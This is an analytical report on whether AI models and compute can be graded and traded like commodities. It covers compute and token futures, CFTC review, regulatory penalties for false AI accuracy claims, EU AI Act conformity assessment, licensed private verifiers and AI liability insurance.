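Government bodies may be better placed than companies to run neutral tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, now takes models that researchers voluntarily submit and tests them on data the models haven't seen. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet offer a safety grade for chat models.

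Formal agreement doesn't guarantee a good limit, either. China's standard went through a national standards committee, but that alone doesn't show whether its 90% limit is strict enough.

### Use by buyers and prediction of incidents

The schemes' own publications give little sign that buyers rely on the grades. MLCommons says that organisations can begin using its benchmarks and labels to assess suppliers, but this isn't evidence that any have. The Future of Life Institute lists many newspapers and magazines that have covered its index, which shows that journalists read it but not necessarily that buyers use it. Better evidence would be tenders that require a certain grade, or a price difference between grades like the one in the corn futures contract.

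These publications don't show that better grades predict fewer incidents, either. Suppose 1% of businesses using models graded Good have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of those using models graded Fair. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 businesses in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the possibility that cautious businesses both choose better-graded models and supervise them more closely.

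Incident counts can be misleading for companies too, because a company that never looked for incidents would have fewer on record. Anthropic, which got the best mark in the index, searched hundreds of millions of its own records and published the cases of unauthorised access it found. Researchers testing whether grades predict harm should therefore use incidents that customers, insurers or other outsiders report, rather than those developers choose to disclose.

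## Attempts to trade AI by specification

A futures exchange is a hard test of whether a good is standard enough to grade. The buyer and seller are strangers, and both have to accept delivery, or a cash payment in its place, on the contract's wording alone. Since May 2026 several exchanges have announced or begun work on contracts tied to AI. The contracts and proposals so far use three different units:

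- An hour of a named chip, such as Nvidia's H100. Chips of this kind, called GPUs, do the calculations that train and run AI models, and many AI companies rent them.
- A token from a model of some minimum quality. Providers usually charge for AI by the million tokens.
- A completed task, such as answering a customer's question to a stated standard.

The chip-hour is the easiest unit to specify, but it doesn't measure how good the AI is. Completed tasks, the unit closest to what a buyer wants, are the hardest to specify.

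### An hour of a named chip

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gives the terms for futures contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for a month (24 × 365 / 12). Traders agree on a price per hour for any of the next 36 months, and the contract settles in cash against an index of rental prices from the data company Silicon Data.

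Suppose a company will need 100 H100s next March and buys 100 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index rises to $3.00, the contracts gain $0.50 × 730 hours × 100 contracts = $36,500. This covers the extra rent if the company's provider has also raised its price by 50 cents. If the provider has raised it by 80 cents, the company is still $21,900 short. Such gaps are likely because GPU capacity varies by chip, location and contract terms (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*).

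Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival of CME, announced its own cash-settled contracts in May 2026, based on an index from the company Ornn. They are expected to cover the H100, H200, B200 and RTX 5090 chips, according to Structured Retail Products' *ICE and Ornn plan GPU compute futures launch*. The contracts have no grade factors and name one manufacturer's products, much as the London Metal Exchange names approved brands of nickel.

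ICE also plans contracts on an index called COIL, which, according to Markets Media, adjusts GPU prices for energy and converts them to one stable unit. COIL's publisher has separate versions for training and for inference (running a trained model to get answers). *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the prediction market prefers a separate contract for each chip. A universal unit would concentrate trading in one contract, but its conversion rates would be wrong for some users. For example, a new chip might train models twice as fast as an H100 but produce answers only one and a half times as fast.

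### The Standard Inference Token

A company that buys answers through an endpoint pays for tokens and may never rent a chip. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, designs a contract for a million "Standard Inference Tokens". A token qualifies if it comes from a model that scores at least:

- 86% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
- 67% on HumanEval, which has short programming problems
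- 92% on GSM8K, which has school maths problems

Xing, an independent researcher, bases these limits on the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024 and compares them to the limits on density and sulphur in crude oil contracts. But the sulphur limit is a maximum for an impurity, while Xing's limits are all minimums for ability, so a model that met them would qualify even if it answered every dangerous request.

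The limits also no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. The best models now get nearly full marks on far harder maths tests, but a much cheaper model can also meet the 92% minimum on school maths. By Xing's figures, the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025. The limits could still serve as a minimum for simple work, but one contract would then cover models that buyers value very differently.

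Xing tries to deal with this by adjusting prices for capability. The contract settles in cash against an index of providers' prices, weighted by how many tokens each sells, with no provider counting for more than 30%. Before a price enters the index, Xing multiplies it by the standard model's capability score and divides it by the score of the model being priced. If the standard model scores 80, a model that scores 96 and costs $3 enters the index at $3 × 80 / 96 = $2.50.

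The price adjustment depends entirely on a capability score that the contract terms don't define. If the score is the average of the three benchmarks, the standard is (86 + 67 + 92) / 3, or 81.7. No model can score above 100, so the formula can reduce a price by at most about 18%. A model that costs $25 per million tokens would count as at least $20.42, however capable it is.

This would distort the index. Suppose all the other qualifying models just meet the limits and cost $1. If the $25 model has a perfect score and sells 20% of the tokens, the index is $4.88. If its share grows to 30% because some customers switch to it, the index rises by 40% to $6.83, although no provider has changed its price. A provider of $1 tokens that had sold futures to protect itself against falling prices would have to pay out, with no extra income to cover the loss.

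The New York Cotton Exchange's fixed price differences caused similar trouble, and the same remedy, using actual differences in value, might work for a token index. The index could estimate what buyers pay for extra capability, but the estimates would need frequent updates and would be unreliable for any class of model with few sales.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work. One model might answer a question in 500 tokens at $2 per million, while another reasons through 5,000 tokens at $1 per million. The second model's tokens are half the price, but its answer costs five times as much. Xing acknowledges that models divide text into tokens differently, but argues that the industry has accepted the token as a measure of workload. The industry does bill by the token, but that doesn't make a million tokens from one model equivalent to a million from another.

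Xing's simulations suggest that the futures would reduce the volatility of companies' costs by 62% to 78%. They provide little evidence about whether tokens are standard enough to trade, because they assume a single token price. Each company buys particular models, whose prices may not move with the index. In Xing's formula, the share of variance that a hedge removes is the square of the correlation between the price a company pays and the index. A hedge therefore removes 72% of the variance if the correlation is 0.85, but only 25% if it is 0.5.

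The published results are also slightly inconsistent. Xing says hedging reduces standard deviation by 62% to 78% across the three scenarios, but in the pessimistic scenario it removes 78% of the variance, which is a 53% reduction in standard deviation.

China may be the first to try a futures contract on AI tokens. The Standard's *China works on AI token futures market* cites unnamed sources who say that the Shanghai Futures Exchange is researching one, but that the work is preliminary and it is too early to set a launch date. *Shanghai to Launch New Electricity, Computing Power Futures* (Qi, 2026) reports that the city's government also wants to prepare futures on computing power.

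### Listing a task instead of a brand

The best argument for trading AI by specification comes from The Grid, a company that sells such a market. Its paper *The Birth of a New Commodity Class* argues that a contract for a particular model would expire before many people traded it, because developers retire models so quickly. It makes the same objection to GPU-hours, because hardware keeps changing. Xing puts Nvidia's product cycle at 18 to 24 months, so one or two new chips could well appear before CME's most distant contract expires.

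The Grid compares its approach to the corn contract, which specifies No. 2 yellow corn but not the seed or the tractor. It would define a task by minimum standards for intelligence, latency (how long an answer takes) and throughput (how much the supplier can process in a given time). Any supplier that met them could deliver, using any model and chips. Delivery would be physical, meaning the exchange would send the buyer's requests to the supplier and return the answers.

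The Grid has an interest in persuading people that models are interchangeable, and its evidence is weak. It cites Stanford HAI's finding that the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. This shows that voters on one website like the leading models about equally, not that a company could swap one for another in its software. The Grid also notes that providers charge different prices for the same open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, which it treats as a single product without a proper market price. But audits have found that providers' versions of a model can differ, so some of the price differences may reflect quality.

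The Grid is right that a specification can outlast any brand. But suppliers still have to be tested against it, and most of the grader's work remains after the three minimums are set. The intelligence test would need new questions as often as any other benchmark, so the task is a less stable unit than The Grid suggests. The exchange would also have to test suppliers continuously, because each would have good reason to use the cheapest model that passes. Checking which model a supplier uses wouldn't help, since the supplier never promised a particular one.

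The three minimums describe a service and don't establish whether any one task was done properly. A contract for completed tasks would need an acceptance test for each kind of work. A program can check figures copied from invoices into a spreadsheet, but a research report is much harder to test, which is why Epoch AI graded its staff's tasks by hand.

Unlike corn buyers, AI buyers also have to send the supplier data, which might include customers' emails or the company's own code. Many businesses wouldn't send this to whichever supplier offered the lowest price that minute. A workable specification would need to limit what suppliers can do with the data, and somebody would have to check that they obeyed.

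### The regulator's doubts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires American futures exchanges to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. In August 2026 its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asked the public whether contracts on computing power could meet this requirement. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough. Companies negotiate most deals in private, and prices vary widely by provider, region and type of contract. The request names an hour's rental of a B200 chip and a volume of inference tokens as possible units, and asks what "quality or grade adjustments" would make units from different producers interchangeable. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) calls defining the commodity a threshold issue.

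The CFTC is concerned about manipulation. Some indexes use the rates that providers post, which a provider can change at any time. Suppose a provider holds 10,000 contracts of CME's size and raises its rate enough to raise the index by 10 cents. It gains $0.10 × 730 × 10,000 = $730,000, and it may lose very little business if most of its customers have private deals. A rule like the one in American cotton law, which excludes prices from markets with too few sales, would reduce this risk.

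These doubts matter even more for tokens. Every H100 is built to the same design, yet the CFTC still isn't sure that an hour on one is a standard good. Tokens from different developers' models have much less in common. However, the wide spread in GPU prices may come mostly from private bargaining, and a public futures price could reduce it. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called the request for comment a first step towards clear rules, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026).

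CME had planned to start trading compute futures on October 5, but Campbell reported that it wouldn't have approval by then (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). In August, CME's Duffy had already questioned the long review, since Kalshi was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

The comment period closed on October 20. Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. Ornn wanted the CFTC to apply its existing rules flexibly. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked the CFTC to permit contracts on token prices as well as GPU rents. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that a separate CFTC review of two rental futures, presumably CME's, was due to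 run until November 9.

On November 18, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for compute futures. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that investors were meanwhile funding price indexes and technology for physical delivery. Physical delivery would test standardisation better than cash settlement, because a buyer would have to accept and use a stranger's computing capacity.

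### Why none of the contracts grades safety

The contracts closest to trading specify a chip or a price index. Xing and The Grid add minimums for capability, and The Grid also adds speed, but neither sets a limit on violations. The exchanges' announced plans aren't known to include one either. The CFTC's questions about customer protection concern people who trade the contracts, not people a model might harm.

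This isn't surprising, because companies mainly use futures to protect themselves against price changes. The rent for an H100 is the same whether the model running on it refuses dangerous requests or answers them all. Safety could affect the price of tokens, but much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, so traders have little reason to include safety in the contract. A contract with only capability minimums could even encourage suppliers to make their models less safe. If safety filters cost money to run, a supplier that removed them could undercut the others and still meet the contract's terms.

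An exchange could prevent this without pricing safety. It could require a safety check separate from the grade, like the aflatoxin test for export corn. A token or task contract could allow only models with a current safety certificate from a grader independent of both the exchange and the suppliers.

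## Legal and financial penalties for a false grade

A token exchange that required safety certificates would also need someone with the power to punish false ones. Regulators have already acted against AI companies for false figures, but those companies had graded their own products, and most of the penalties were mild.

### Accuracy figures as the offence

Workado advertised its tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text as over 98% accurate. According to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleged that the model behind the tool could classify only academic writing well, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. In testing, the model correctly identified only 53% of non-academic texts written by an AI. At that rate, it would miss about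 47 in every 100 AI-written adverts, compared with about two if it were 98% accurate on them. The 53% figure doesn't measure how often the tool mistook human writing for AI writing.

The FTC gave the order final approval on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise its detectors' accuracy without reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four yearly reports. Most of the order lasts 20 years. None of its nine provisions requires a payment, so customers got no refund. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but breaking the order would cost Workado over $50,000 per violation.

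Pieces Technologies made a bolder claim about software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. It advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact. To support the claim with 95% confidence, somebody would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no such error. The result would also depend on what Pieces counted as severe.

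Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) reports that state law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none and denied wrongdoing. For five years it must tell customers about known risks and limits of its products. If it advertises an error rate, it must either explain how it defined and calculated the rate or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. The settlement therefore encourages outside grading but does not require it.

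Later cases have mostly concerned what a product does, not how accurately it does it:

- Growth Cave claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of setting up and running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) says users still had to upload adverts and set appointments by hand.
- Cox Media Group and two marketing firms sold an AI service that supposedly aimed adverts using conversations picked up by smart devices. It really used email lists bought from data brokers. The FTC (2026) made the three firms pay $930,000 in total.
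- A Texas court ruled against TikTok in September 2026, partly because its "Restricted Mode" often failed to filter out content unsuitable for minors. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (September 2026) says penalties will be decided at trial. This is the closest of the three to a false safety grade, and Texas used the same statute as in the Pieces case.

A false percentage can also lead to criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero and workers abroad were completing the purchases. But investors had put in over $40 million, and prosecutors are less likely to pursue a case in which a false grade led a customer to overpay for tokens.

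Credit ratings are probably the best precedent for an independent grader. In 2015 Standard & Poor's, which had argued that its ratings were only opinions, paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The settlement shows that a grader can be made to pay a large sum, although the payment came years after investors had lost their money.

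### What a contract offers

A buyer can also make the seller promise a certain quality. In US sales law, a description of the goods that forms part of the bargain creates a warranty, so a seller who agrees to deliver No. 2 corn must deliver corn of that grade. These rules cover goods, and a court might not count access to a model over an API as a good, so a buyer of AI is safer with the promise written into the contract. Standard terms rarely include one. Under them, the seller commonly provides the model "as is" and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

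The usual exception is uptime. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a month for a model, and the provider promises 99.9% uptime or a 10% service credit. If the service is down for two hours, the firm gets $2,000 off its bill. The next month the model sends customers' records to the wrong people, which costs the firm $1 million. The service never went down, so the firm gets no credit. Even if the firm can prove that the provider broke some other promise, it can recover at most $240,000 under the limit on damages.

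A promised violation rate wouldn't necessarily help a firm hold a model's provider liable. If the provider promises a rate of no more than 0.1%, the model can give 1,000 forbidden answers in a million without breaking that promise, even if one of them causes a disaster. The firm would have to show that the overall rate exceeded 0.1%, and the provider could reply that the firm's own instructions had caused the failures.

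People outside the contract usually can't rely on it, but they can sue the business that used the AI, as a passenger did after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, but the ruling didn't require a developer to pay anything.

A large customer could negotiate better terms, such as a price cut for each step by which the violation rate exceeds the limit, like the discount on No. 3 corn. For a few named failures, such as leaking customer records, it could also ask the provider to accept a much higher limit on damages and keep the logs needed to determine who was at fault. Small customers mostly have to accept the standard terms.

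### Outside assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. The assessment is a check against legal requirements, and most developers of stand-alone systems can do it themselves.

An outside assessor, called a notified body, must assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, in certain circumstances. It must also assess AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law for that product requires outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets some manufacturers avoid an assessor if the product's own law offers that option and they apply official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. A general-purpose model sold through an endpoint doesn't need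 a notified body's certificate just because it is powerful.

Each country has a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors these bodies. Assessors already approved under product laws can check AI systems during a transitional period, but must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The European Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment required before the sale of systems that the EU's AI Office supervises.

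The AI Act's application dates have moved because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its date is largely exempt until its design changes significantly, and must then meet the full requirements. The same rule would be sensible for grades, but frequent small updates will make it hard to judge when a system has changed significantly.

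Under *Article 31* of the EU AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the developers it assesses and their competitors, and may not sell them consultancy. It also needs liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. But *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports that scholars have criticized the assessors for being private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. The Gujarat pollution trial suggests taking this criticism seriously, because Article 31 doesn't require assessors to be assigned at random or paid from a common fund.

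The developer remains responsible for its system, and the assessor for its own work. Under *Article 99* of the EU AI Act, either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties. Giving an assessor misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so an assessor with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. That may not be enough to deter an assessor whose largest client brings in more than that.

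These fines don't compensate anyone. National law determines whether a victim can sue the assessor, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 in a case about French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A German patient lost her case against TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the maker's quality system, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Injured people will have a clearer claim against AI manufacturers under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive doesn't cover a business that simply received a worse model than it paid for.

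### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private assessors. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

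The idea is attractive because private firms can hire specialists and change their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it works only if the government can tell a strict regulator from a lax one. That is possible for common failures, such as forbidden answers on a secret set of prompts, but much harder for disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 10% chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is 90% under the strict regulator and 59% under the lax one, so a clean record would barely distinguish them. Companies would also have a reason to prefer the lax regulator.

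In 2025, California considered Senate Bill 813, by Jerry McNerney, which would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May. Fathom, a non-profit that supported it, has promoted similar "independent verification organisations" in other states.

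Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to get certified, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable, because the developer would be protected even if its model was dangerous. It would be safer to withdraw the protection whenever a back-check contradicted the certificate, and to make the verifier help pay any damages.

An earlier draft of SB 53, the main AI safety law that California passed that September, would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law instead forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from them. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These provisions are closer to the law against false grain certificates than anything in the Workado order is, but they apply to developers' own statements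 and don't create a licensed grader.

### Insurance

Insurers could enforce grades without new laws. If 1% of businesses using models graded Good have a $200,000 claim each year, and 2% of those using models graded Fair do, the expected annual cost per business is $2,000 for Good models and $4,000 for Fair ones. If premiums reflected that difference, a business using a Fair model would save $2,000 a year by switching to a Good one. Insurers could also refuse to cover ungraded models for risky uses. Fire insurers did something similar for electrical goods when they supported Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body founded in 1894.

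An insurer loses money when a grade is too generous, so it has reason to check the grader's work. But if the insurer cancels a policy because the certificate was false, the innocent customer loses its cover. The policy should let the insurer pay the customer first and then recover the money from the developer or grader.

Some insurance policies already resemble a guarantee of quality. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, so in effect it both grades the model and guarantees its performance. The insurance linked to AIUC-1 works similarly.

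Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Many older policies don't mention AI and might therefore cover some of the harm it causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions, one of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Under a blanket exclusion, a better grade brings no insurance benefit, because every model is uninsured however safe it is.

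Insurers lack the loss data to set prices by grade. By a standard formula, estimating how often claims occur to within 20%, with 90% confidence, takes about 68 claims. At one claim per 100 businesses a year, an insurer would have to follow 6,800 businesses in each grade for a year, and many would change models in that time. The formula also assumes that claims are independent, but one bad update to a popular model could cause many claims at once. If it caused 1,000 claims of $200,000 each, the insurer would owe $200 million. For now, premiums probably reflect underwriters' judgement more than any measured difference between grades.

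### The sanctions that AI lacks

Commodity markets have combined several penalties, and AI has only parts of them.

| Sanction | Commodities | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prison for a false certificate | Up to five years under American grain law | Only under general laws, such as those against fraud |
| Loss of the grader's licence | Grain agencies can lose their authority to inspect | Mainly for assessors under the EU AI Act |
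| Delisting of the producer | London's gold market removes refiners | Bans from voluntary schemes such as AILuminate |
| Appeal inspection | Either party can call for one before or during loading | No general right for buyers |

Prison sentences alone didn't prevent false grading of grain, as the scandal of the 1970s showed. A penalty deters a seller only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from cheating. If a provider can make $1 million by substituting a cheaper model and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million. If audits raise that chance to 50%, the penalty need only exceed $2 million. Since an audit of an endpoint can cost less than a dollar, more testing is a much cheaper deterrent than large fines.

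Licences and delisting are harder to introduce because they depend on buyers insisting on them, and AI buyers don't yet. Large buyers could change this by accepting only models with a current certificate from an approved grader. Governments could start by requiring certificates for their own purchases, without waiting for a general licensing law.

Appeals would be the simplest to add. Heavier penalties would make them more necessary, because auditors can wrongly accuse honest providers. The provider would have to keep the tested version, with its settings, filters and hidden instructions, for as long as anyone could challenge the grade, even after it stopped selling the model.
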